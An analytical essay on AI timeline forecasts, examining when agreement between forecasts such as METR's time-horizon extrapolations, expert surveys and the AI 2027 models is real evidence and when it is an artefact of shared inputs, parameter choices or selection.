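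The shape of the curve also matters more when the finish line is distant. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter sets how much easier each doubling is than the one before. According to METR, changing that parameter alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

It isn't clear what would count as a very long task. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up. The parts of a long task must depend on each other, as when an engineer debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes another fault. But most projects that take people months involve colleagues and managers, and the tasks behind METR's time horizons involved neither. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR says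 its tasks don't settle which meaning is right, because none of them involved repeated exchanges with a person.

A longer horizon also does not translate directly into automation. An AI with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. A company might therefore have AI with a horizon of more than one month and still employ most of its engineers.

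### Every task or every occupation

Full automation of labour is the most distant of the common finish lines, and experts' answers depend heavily on how the question describes it. In October 2023, a survey asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones, AI that could do any task a human can and AI that could do any occupation.

| Milestone | 10% probability by | 50% probability by |
|---|---|---|
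| Any task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Any occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so an AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the researchers' median date for AI doing every occupation was 69 years later than their median date for every task. Perhaps "occupation" made them think of responsibility, trust and dealing with other people, while "task" suggested something closer to a test question. The change of wording moved the median more than any choice of data or curve discussed so far, except those that rule out arrival altogether.

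These dates are best read as a record of what researchers expected in 2023. When they answered, GPT-4 was seven months old, and Nguyen and Fithian put its time horizon at about four minutes. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods could achieve artificial general intelligence. That result addresses a different question and doesn't imply a date, since it is compatible with an early arrival by some other method. Comparing it with the 2023 medians, or with a one-month horizon on software tasks, would treat three different finish lines as one.

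## When is agreement between forecasts evidence, and when is it an artefact?

When one analyst's choices can move an arrival date by years, a natural safeguard is a second forecast that reaches the same date by a different method. Forecasters often cite such agreement as support for their dates. How much support it gives depends on how likely the forecasts were to agree even if the date was wrong.

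### The case for trusting agreement

Suppose three analysts use different data and different methods, each with its own flaws. If the methods carried no information, so that each date was equally likely to fall anywhere in a 50-year range, all three dates would fall within five years of one another 2.8% of the time. If each method had a standard error of two years around the true date, they would fall that close together 82% of the time. Such close agreement is therefore strong evidence that the methods work, since it is about 29 times as likely if they do as if they don't.

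That figure depends on the analysts' errors being independent. If all three had taken their growth rate from the same chart, their dates would be close together whether or not the chart was right, and the ratio would fall towards one.

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) brought together several ways of forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to take the world into a qualitatively different future.

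| Basis of the estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Bio Anchors: computing power, by comparison with brains | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Length of the search and investment so far, without success | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

A survey of opinions and a calculation based on the human brain seem to have little in common, yet their medians are only five years apart. An extrapolation of economic history also pointed to explosive growth by 2043–2065. But the estimate based on how long people have been trying to build AI gives a far lower probability for 2060. Karnofsky used it to judge how much proof the other estimates needed, rather than as a competing forecast. That is defensible, but the number of methods that agree then depends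 on which ones the analyst counts as forecasts.

Karnofsky disclosed that he was co-head of Open Philanthropy, the funder that had produced many of the underlying reports. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, a critical review, found that credible experts had examined all but two of the funder's reports. Outside review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't make reports from the same organisation independent of each other.

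Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They used three methods, starting from METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo wrote that all three "gave basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident as a result.

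### Robustness in biology and climate science

The biologist Richard Levins gave the argument its best-known form in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), where he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The "lies" are models of a population, which are all strictly false because they leave things out. But if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

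The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurement and perception in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). We trust that a table is there partly because we can both see and touch it, and sight and touch go wrong in different ways. Wimsatt also warned about false robustness. Biologists had published many models that agreed that natural selection between groups was too weak to matter, but Michael Wade showed in 1978 that these models shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak.

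Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober asked in 1993 why agreement between false models should be evidence of anything. If we knew that one model was true, whatever they all implied would have to be true. If they are all false, they may agree only because of something they have in common. This objection applies to curve fitting, since nobody thinks AI progress follows an exponential or a quadratic exactly. If both curves give the same date, the analyst learns that the choice between them matters little, but a shortage of chips could still delay AI past that date.

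Wendy Parker considered the same problem in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011). Agreement should raise our confidence in a prediction only if agreement is more likely when the prediction is true than when it is false. She doubted that anyone had shown this for the climate models of the time. Researchers had gathered whatever models were available, without trying to cover the full range of plausible assumptions, and the models shared some errors.

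### Forecasts that share their inputs

The three methods of August 2026 share most of their calculations. In the AI Futures Project's model, each method helps set the level of capability at which the automated coder arrives, and the same model then estimates when AI will reach that level. The model put current AI at 161 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, rising by 15 points a year. At that pace, two methods that disagreed by five points about the required level would give dates only about four months apart, whereas an error in the pace would make all three dates wrong.

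Kokotajlo also guessed the parameters for all three methods, and the team then calculated the dates. The forecasters' final estimates, which combined the model with their own judgment, differed much more, with medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. So the date seems to depend more on who chooses the parameters than on which method they use.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. Take n forecasts with errors of equal size, and let r be the correlation between any two of the errors. The forecasts are then worth as much as this many independent ones:

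effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each forecast has error variance s², the average of n independent forecasts has error variance s² / n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

| Correlation between errors | Five forecasts count as | Any number of forecasts counts as at most |
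|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A correlation of 0.8 arises when a shared input, such as the assumed growth rate, accounts for four-fifths of the variance in each forecast's error. Forecasters can't calculate this correlation from the published dates, because nobody knows the errors until the milestone arrives. Climate scientists, however, can compare their models with the observed climate. Pennell and Reichler's *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011) did this and found that 24 models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. According to the formula, a correlation of just 0.09 would produce that reduction.

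Shared assumptions can be harder to spot than shared data. In a 2024 review, Convergence Analysis found that most of the recent median forecasts put transformative AI 10 to 40 years away, even where the methods looked very different. Many of these forecasts relied on the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AI will keep improving as developers use more computing power. Bio Anchors and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, for example, use different methods to estimate the computing power required, but both then project when developers will be able to afford it.

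In November 2026 a single METR report influenced many forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the report the biggest single influence on their new forecast that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also cited it when explaining his move from "at least the better part of a decade" to superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report "updated many towards shorter timelines."

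These writers also had other evidence, such as AI's recent results in mathematics, and a good report should change many minds. But if Anthropic's true speed-up is close to 1.3, their forecasts are probably all too early. METR's estimate helped to produce their agreement, so the agreement can't confirm the estimate.

The report also showed that the agreement in August had guaranteed little. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The agreement was between three ways of setting one parameter, so it did not test the rest of the model.

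### Choosing until the dates match

Analysts can also reach agreement by selecting which results to report. Suppose each defensible specification has a 20% chance of giving a date near the consensus. An analyst who can pick among ten independent specifications then has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one that does. If five analysts have that freedom, all five can report a date near the consensus 57% of the time. If each ran only one specification, fixed in advance, all five would get a date near the consensus 0.03% of the time.

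Real specifications overlap, so ten of them may offer no more variety than three independent ones. One analyst would then succeed 49% of the time and all five would succeed 2.8% of the time, still almost 90 times as often as if they had no choice of specification.

These figures show what effect selection could have, but not how often it happens. Selection can also be unintentional. The AI Futures Project authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose parameters in August. They tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland saw the output of a simplified model of programmers' speed-up before setting its parameters.

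That simplified model shows how much room the parameters leave. It assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially:

wait = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Those guesses imply 4.2 doublings over 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The post also mentions a doubling time of 3.6 months, based on surveys of Anthropic's staff. That would bring the date forward to late 2027. With a current speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030.

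Forecasters can also change the threshold that a forecast depends on. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by about six months. Opus 4.6 may well have shown that the old requirement was too strict. But the update also added the model's measured horizon to its data, so the same model influenced the forecast in two ways.

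### Fast trends and wide intervals

When a quantity grows quickly, forecasters can disagree widely about the threshold it must reach and still predict similar dates. If time horizons double every 4.3 months, a forecaster who requires a one-month horizon and another who requires a 125-year horizon would give dates less than four years apart.

Revenue extrapolations are also fairly insensitive to the choice of threshold. In one from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), leading AI companies' revenue grows 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would bring the date forward by only 20 months.

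This insensitivity helps anyone who only wants a date, since the exact threshold hardly matters. But it holds only if the growth rate is right, and the dates being close together is not evidence that it is.

Forecast dates little more than a year apart can imply very different waiting times. The methods that Lifland and colleagues compared in November gave median dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028 for AI able to replace human AI researchers. The gap is about 16 months, but measured from November 2026 the longest wait is about six times the shortest, a large difference for a government planning its response.

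Wide intervals also make agreement look stronger. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The two intervals overlap, but a forecast of 2065 would also fall within Lifland's, so the overlap shows only that the two forecasts don't contradict each other.

Wide intervals can also show that forecasts are not independent. Suppose five forecasters each state a standard error of eight years, but their central dates have a standard deviation of only two. If their errors were independent, their central dates would be this close only 0.7% of the time. Either the stated errors are too large or the forecasters share most of them. Some shared error is innocent, since a war that cut off the supply of chips would delay AI and shift every forecast's error in the same direction. This comparison can't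 distinguish such errors from those caused by copying or tuning, but it is a reason not to count the forecasts as five independent ones.

### Three singularities within three years

The most striking historical case of agreement began with a study of world population. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published it in *Science* in 1960 under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a hyperbola to population estimates covering nearly two thousand years:

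population = C / (T − t)

Here t is the year, T is the year in which the curve reaches infinity, and C is a constant. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) gives T as about 2026 and C as about 215,000, which works if population is in millions. For 1958 the curve gives just over 3 billion people, close to the actual figure. For 2020 it gives more than 30 billion, about four times the actual figure. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that population left the hyperbolic trend around 1970.

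Other researchers applied similar curves to lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov found that the intervals between milestones shrank by a factor of about 2.67 each time. Infinitely many such intervals add up to a finite time, and Panov's sequence ended in 2004. Theodore Modis compiled a different list, which Ray Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) reports that Modis's list runs from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA.

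Andrey Korotayev reanalysed both lists. The gap between two milestones gives a rate of milestones per year, and hyperbolas fitted to those rates were:

- Modis–Kurzweil list: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)
- Panov list: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

Population data and two lists of milestones gave dates of 2026, 2027 and 2029. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, wrote that Australian, Russian and American researchers had independently calculated that a crucial turning point would come around the middle of this century.

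The lists are less independent than that suggests. Bellina and colleagues say both lists refer to the same phenomena, such as the origin of life and the Cambrian explosion, with slight variations. The dates 2027 and 2029 also both come from Korotayev's procedure, and he had already published work explaining von Foerster's population curve. There is no sign that he tuned the fits to match 2026, but the population date was already known when the milestone dates appeared.

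The shape of the curve may come from how people compile such lists. People know recent history in more detail and tend to count more of it as important. Suppose each event on a list is half as long ago as the one before: 8 billion years, 4 billion, 2 billion and so on. An event T years ago is followed by a gap of T/2 years, so the rate at that point is 2/T. This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity when the list is compiled, and its coefficient of 2 is close to the fitted 2.054 and 1.886. A scholar in the year 1000 who chose milestones the same way would have found a singularity around the year 1000. History may really have accelerated, but we can't tell from a good fit to such a list whether it did or whether the pattern comes from the compiler's perspective.

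A good fit is also weak evidence for the date. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) reports an R² of 0.9989 for the 2029 curve. But moving the singularity from 2029 to 2004 changes the distance to an event a million years ago by only 0.0025%, and to an event a thousand years ago by 2.5%. Both changes are invisible on a logarithmic scale covering billions of years, so only the last few milestones carry information about the date. One analysis of Panov's list gave 2004, and another gave 2027.

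The curves also describe different processes. The number of people follows a hyperbola, whereas for milestones the hyperbola describes how often they occur, and their total grows only logarithmically until just before the singularity. Bellina and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating the two as one process. They add that the singularity appears only when modellers treat growth as continuous. If the same models advance in separate steps, growth is still explosive but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

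Even those who accept the date disagree about what will happen then. Kurzweil expects technology to speed up enormously, while Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, thinks the pace of change will probably slow from then on.

The apparent agreement also depends on which forecasts we include. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* gives Kurzweil's own date for the singularity as 2045. Johansen and Sornette fitted a more flexible curve to population and economic data in 2001 and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a singularity between 2005 and 2030. That window is wide enough to include 2026, 2027 and 2029.

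Friday 13 November 2026 has passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. By coincidence, Patel published that same day the essay forecasting superintelligence by 2030.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) treats uncertainty more carefully. Roodman fitted a curve that can also reach infinity to world economic output since 10,000 BCE, but added random shocks whose effects carry forward. The model therefore gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one, and each observation can be compared with the model's prediction from the previous one. Growth was faster than the model would have predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower in recent decades. The range of 2043–2065 in Karnofsky's comparison comes from this work, which is not fully independent of von Foerster's curve because economists estimate ancient output largely from ancient population.

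### Always thirty years away

Convergence Analysis also discusses Platt's law, the observation that for decades people have predicted that advanced AI was about 30 years away. If forecasters share a habit of choosing a number of years that feels right, their agreement is better evidence of that habit than of when advanced AI will arrive.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a version of this idea in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They collected 95 dated predictions and found that over a third placed AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions did cluster, but nearer 20 years than 30, and most fell outside the cluster.

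It can be reasonable to keep forecasting that AI is the same number of years away. Someone who gave AI a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, if it had not already arrived, would always put the median 30 years away. But such a forecast uses no evidence about recent progress, so a hundred people who reason this way provide no more evidence than one.

How forecasts change over time helps show whether they reflect habit or evidence. Under Platt's law, forecasters always say AI is about 30 years away, so the predicted date gets one year later every year. In the surveys that Convergence Analysis reviews, AI researchers' median date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. A habit of saying "30 years" can't explain why the date became 13 years earlier in one year, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 plausibly can.

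The researchers may also have influenced one another through what economists call an information cascade, in which people sensibly give weight to others' conclusions until new opinions stop adding evidence. In a simple example, people choose in turn between an early and a late date. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three and can see all earlier choices. If the first two people choose the same date, the third should follow them whatever their own clue suggests, and so should everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The two clues in a pair are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9, so one cascade in five settles on the wrong date. A cascade provides no more evidence than the pair who started it, however many people join.

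Forecasters rarely ignore their own evidence completely, but they often defer partly to others. Kokotajlo set the doubling time for programmers' speed-up at five months instead of 3.6, partly out of respect for two colleagues who thought it was longer. In the simplified model, that moves the forecast arrival of the automated coder about six months closer to their view. Deferring to well-informed colleagues may make each forecast more accurate, but it makes agreement between the forecasts less informative.

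One commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not drawn closer together. Lifland found this somewhat concerning, and another reply suggested the team discuss it more. The disagreement is useful to an outside reader because it shows that the two are not simply copying each other. If they talked until they agreed, the reader would learn most from whatever new argument had persuaded them.

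### How far do current forecasts agree?

Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety have "coalesced" around the view that superintelligence is imminent. Forecasts from November 2026 agree that very capable AI could arrive soon, but their dates and probabilities vary widely.

Two of the forecasts below come from a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Another comes from Patel's interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

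| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
| Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | intelligence explosion, leading to AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | the same intelligence explosion | about 20% before 2029 |
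| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030 |

The first two forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down. Only Kokotajlo and Erdil gave probabilities for the same event by the same date, so theirs are the easiest to compare. Patel reports that the two don't see the difference between Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's over 50% as huge, since either figure would justify serious preparation. But Kokotajlo's odds are more than four times Erdil's. Kokotajlo also thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These are different milestones, but how far apart they will be is part of the disagreement.

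Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI systems make AI research more productive. Kokotajlo expects the loop to accelerate progress sharply even without more computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely soon. Agreeing more closely about past trends would not settle the question, because the loop would operate mostly beyond the range of the data.

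Erdil's forecasts have moved earlier too. In April 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put artificial general intelligence about three decades away. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives 2045 as Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work. The milestones differ slightly, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain. But a sceptic who moves towards earlier dates while still rejecting the main argument for them is probably responding to evidence rather than just joining a consensus.

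Access to the same data doesn't guarantee agreement either. When Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, Erdil expected AI to transform economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected this in 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

### A checklist for agreement

Before treating several similar dates as confirmation, a reader can check the following:

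1. Do the forecasts concern the same milestone, with the same probability and the same assumptions about deliberate slowdowns?
2. Which data, growth rates and models do they share? If shared inputs produce a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, even a hundred forecasts count as no more than two.
3. What happens if the main shared input changes? If a doubling time 50% longer moves every date by years, the forecasts have not tested the doubling time.
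4. Did the later forecasters know the earlier date when they chose their parameters, and did they defer to anyone?
5. How many other methods or specifications did the analysts try, and which forecasts did they leave out of the comparison?
6. How large is the disagreement in doublings, or as a ratio of waiting times? Fast growth and near dates can hide large differences.
7. Are the central dates much closer together than the stated uncertainty would lead one to expect?
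8. Which result would have counted as disagreement? If the intervals are so wide that almost any date would have fitted, the agreement is not evidence.

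## Did the two methods behind AI 2027 agree independently?

In April 2025, *AI 2027* presented two methods for estimating when AI could take over the coding at a leading AI company. Both gave 2027, the year this happens in its scenario, as one of the most likely years.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic each chose their own values for both methods, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch chose theirs for the second.

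Method 1 extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, adding doublings until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The first doubling takes 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9), a compromise between METR's long-run rate and its faster recent rates. Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The method then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and allows for AI speeding up research.

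Lifland required a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks (20,000 working hours), while Jurkovic required only a month and a half (about 250 hours). Yet both got a median of 2027. The superexponential curve helps explain why, because before other adjustments, Lifland's 6.3 extra doublings take less than eight months on it, compared with 28 on the exponential curve.

Method 2 starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would score 1.5 on it, roughly what the best people could achieve in eight hours. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would separate that AI from a superhuman coder.

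| Gap to cross (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests and only vague instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Median arrival date** | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

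### What the methods shared

In Lifland and Jurkovic's forecasts, the largest gap in Method 2 is itself estimated with a time-horizon forecast. That forecast uses METR's doubling time and Method 1's probabilities for the shape of growth, and the write-up refers readers back to Method 1 for both. The two methods also use the same allowance for unreleased models and the same estimate of how much AI will speed up research. Method 1's adjustment for speed and cost comes from cutting Method 2's estimate by about half. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed all this and didn't claim that the methods were independent.

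One programming mistake affected both methods. Lifland assumed that AI was making the development of better algorithms about 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. He meant the speed-up halfway between the two to be 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Correcting the mistake made Method 1's median date nine months later.

Lifland also revised both methods in May 2025, before the forecasters had found that bug. Method 1's median moved 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029, and Method 2's moved 15 months later, from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to one and 8 to the other. Two independent forecasts wouldn't normally move that far for largely the same reasons.

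### A starting point that hardly matters

The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One of the main objections was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take:

time = D × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

As n grows, the total approaches D / a. With D = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, the limit is 45 months, so the horizon reaches infinity in under four years, whatever its starting value.

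A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the forecasters' code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter and so requires 36 extra doublings. The table applies the formula to Lifland's ten-year finish line, without the other adjustments.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Wait from 15 minutes | Wait from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 6.1 years | 19.5 years |
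| 5% | 4.2 years | 7.0 years |
| 10% (the forecast's value) | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 15% | 2.3 years | 2.5 years |

With the value used in the forecast, an AI that could do almost nothing would be only eight months behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The full simulation was less extreme because about half of its runs were not superexponential. In the Reddit user's test, the most likely date stayed at mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

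AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* mainly argues that nobody should change the starting horizon alone, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. A much weaker AI would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. If we extend the 10% rule backwards, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take 16 years to double its horizon once and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

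This deals with the nanosecond example but not with ordinary measurement error. If METR had overstated every model's time horizon by a factor of two, the curve would need one extra doubling, which would take less than a month. A forecast of this kind therefore barely changes when all the measured horizons are too high or too low by the same factor.

The forecast date depends strongly on the shrinkage rate, which the original model fixed at 10% in every superexponential run. Raising the rate from 5% to 15% brings the date forward by almost two years. Lifland let the rate vary in the May revision.

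### Judgement behind the curves

titotal also argued that the forecast looked more data-driven than it was. For Method 2, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to past RE-Bench scores and found that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026. But they had assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal let the data set the ceiling, it came out barely above the scores AI had already reached, about 0.6. That can't be the true ceiling, since some people had scored above 1.2, but it shows that the data alone couldn't supply a date.

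The simulations used 80% intervals entered by Lifland and Jurkovic, not the fitted curve. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first claimed that the write-up left these inputs out, then found them in a table and apologised.

A chart on the *AI 2027* website had a similar problem. It showed METR's data with a steep curve rising to a superhuman coder in 2027, but titotal found that the timelines model had not produced the curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The chart also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. AI Futures Project later found that the curve didn't match its caption either, because a bug had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm.

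The chart mattered because Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's text, had cited new AI models that lay near the curve as early, weak support for their forecast. AI Futures Project replied that the real forecasting model predicted lower horizons for 2025, so the same results would have supported early dates even more strongly. That fairly answers the charge of exaggeration, but the authors had chosen the curve to reach a superhuman coder at roughly the scenario's date, so the chart couldn't show that the data implied that date.

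titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on their own blog.

### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project argued that nobody can avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to consider whether AI will change the profession before the degree pays off, and ignoring the question means assuming that advanced AI is far away. Since the data can't settle the date, people can either rely on intuition alone or combine it with an explicit model, which at least lets others see and correct the assumptions. Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, did find mistakes in this case, and the project paid them $500 each for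 doing so.

The authors also pointed out that they had not staked everything on one curve, having given exponential growth at least as much weight as superexponential growth. And they gave two reasons for expecting growth to accelerate:

- As Kwa and colleagues had noted, exponential growth can never reach the infinite time horizon of an AI that can do every task.
- Long projects depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that has these skills for one-year projects may need little more to handle two-year projects.

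The first reason supports acceleration at some point, but not a particular rate or a start in 2025. The second is plausible, but nobody has measured it at those lengths.

The authors conceded several points:

- Fixing the errors and weaknesses that the two critics raised, along with a few others, moved Lifland's Method 1 median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.
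- One of their arguments for superexponential growth was wrong. They had noted that companies were releasing finished models sooner than before, but this makes past progress look faster than it really was.
- The RE-Bench step served little purpose, and they dropped it from their next model.
- They should have tested the model on the past. Run backwards, the faulty code implied that AI had once slowed researchers down, which would have exposed the bug.
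- They should have taken the chart's curve from the model or made clear that they hadn't.

They did not give up the superexponential curve. By December 2025 they thought it deserved more than the original 45%.

Lifland also tried to choose the shrinkage rate more carefully. Without knowing what his answers would imply, he estimated how hard it is for AI to advance from one length of task to another. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 30%. The next model used a median of 8%. The authors thought 30% fitted the past badly and was too aggressive compared with other trends.

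Checking a parameter against other trends is sensible, but those trends are then no longer fully independent evidence for the forecast. The authors wanted the curve to be roughly consistent with forecasts from other benchmarks and from revenue. If time horizons and revenue later give similar dates, as they did in August 2026, part of that agreement may come from choosing the curve this way.

### Which came first, the date or the graph?

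METR published its time-horizon graph only weeks before *AI 2027* appeared. Kokotajlo has said that the graph did not influence the team's timelines because they had already formed their views and mostly finished writing the scenario.

This can be read as independent confirmation. The forecasters named an early date, and another organisation then published data that could have contradicted it. If time horizons had been doubling every two years, even Jurkovic's threshold would have been about 20 years away. METR's data ruled out a rate that slow, which supports taking early dates seriously.

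The data alone don't lead to 2027. When titotal extended METR's own trend line, it reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. People who already expected an early date chose the three assumptions that move the forecast up to 2027: a faster doubling time, an accelerating curve and research speed-ups.

The authors may have built the model around a prior view. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that they had tried to give the scenario the timeline they thought most likely. He has also acknowledged that he probably tuned the parameters towards his existing beliefs to some extent, although he tried not to.

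Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though. Lifland's overall median was 2030, later than either method's result, because he expected problems that the model left out. Lifland also says Kokotajlo moved his own median later, to 2028, in significant part because of the model. METR's graph is best seen as a test that an early date could have failed but didn't. The forecasters then used the model to work out what else would have to be true for that date to be right.

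### Five years later on nearly the same data

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model. It still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but as a function of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The projected horizons therefore grow more slowly if investment slows and faster if AI speeds up research. The main milestone became the automated coder, which doesn't have to be as fast or cheap as the superhuman coder.

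To compare the models, the authors ran both with Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth. The forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Reason for the change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller research speed-ups before AI can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
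| New parameter values | 1 year |

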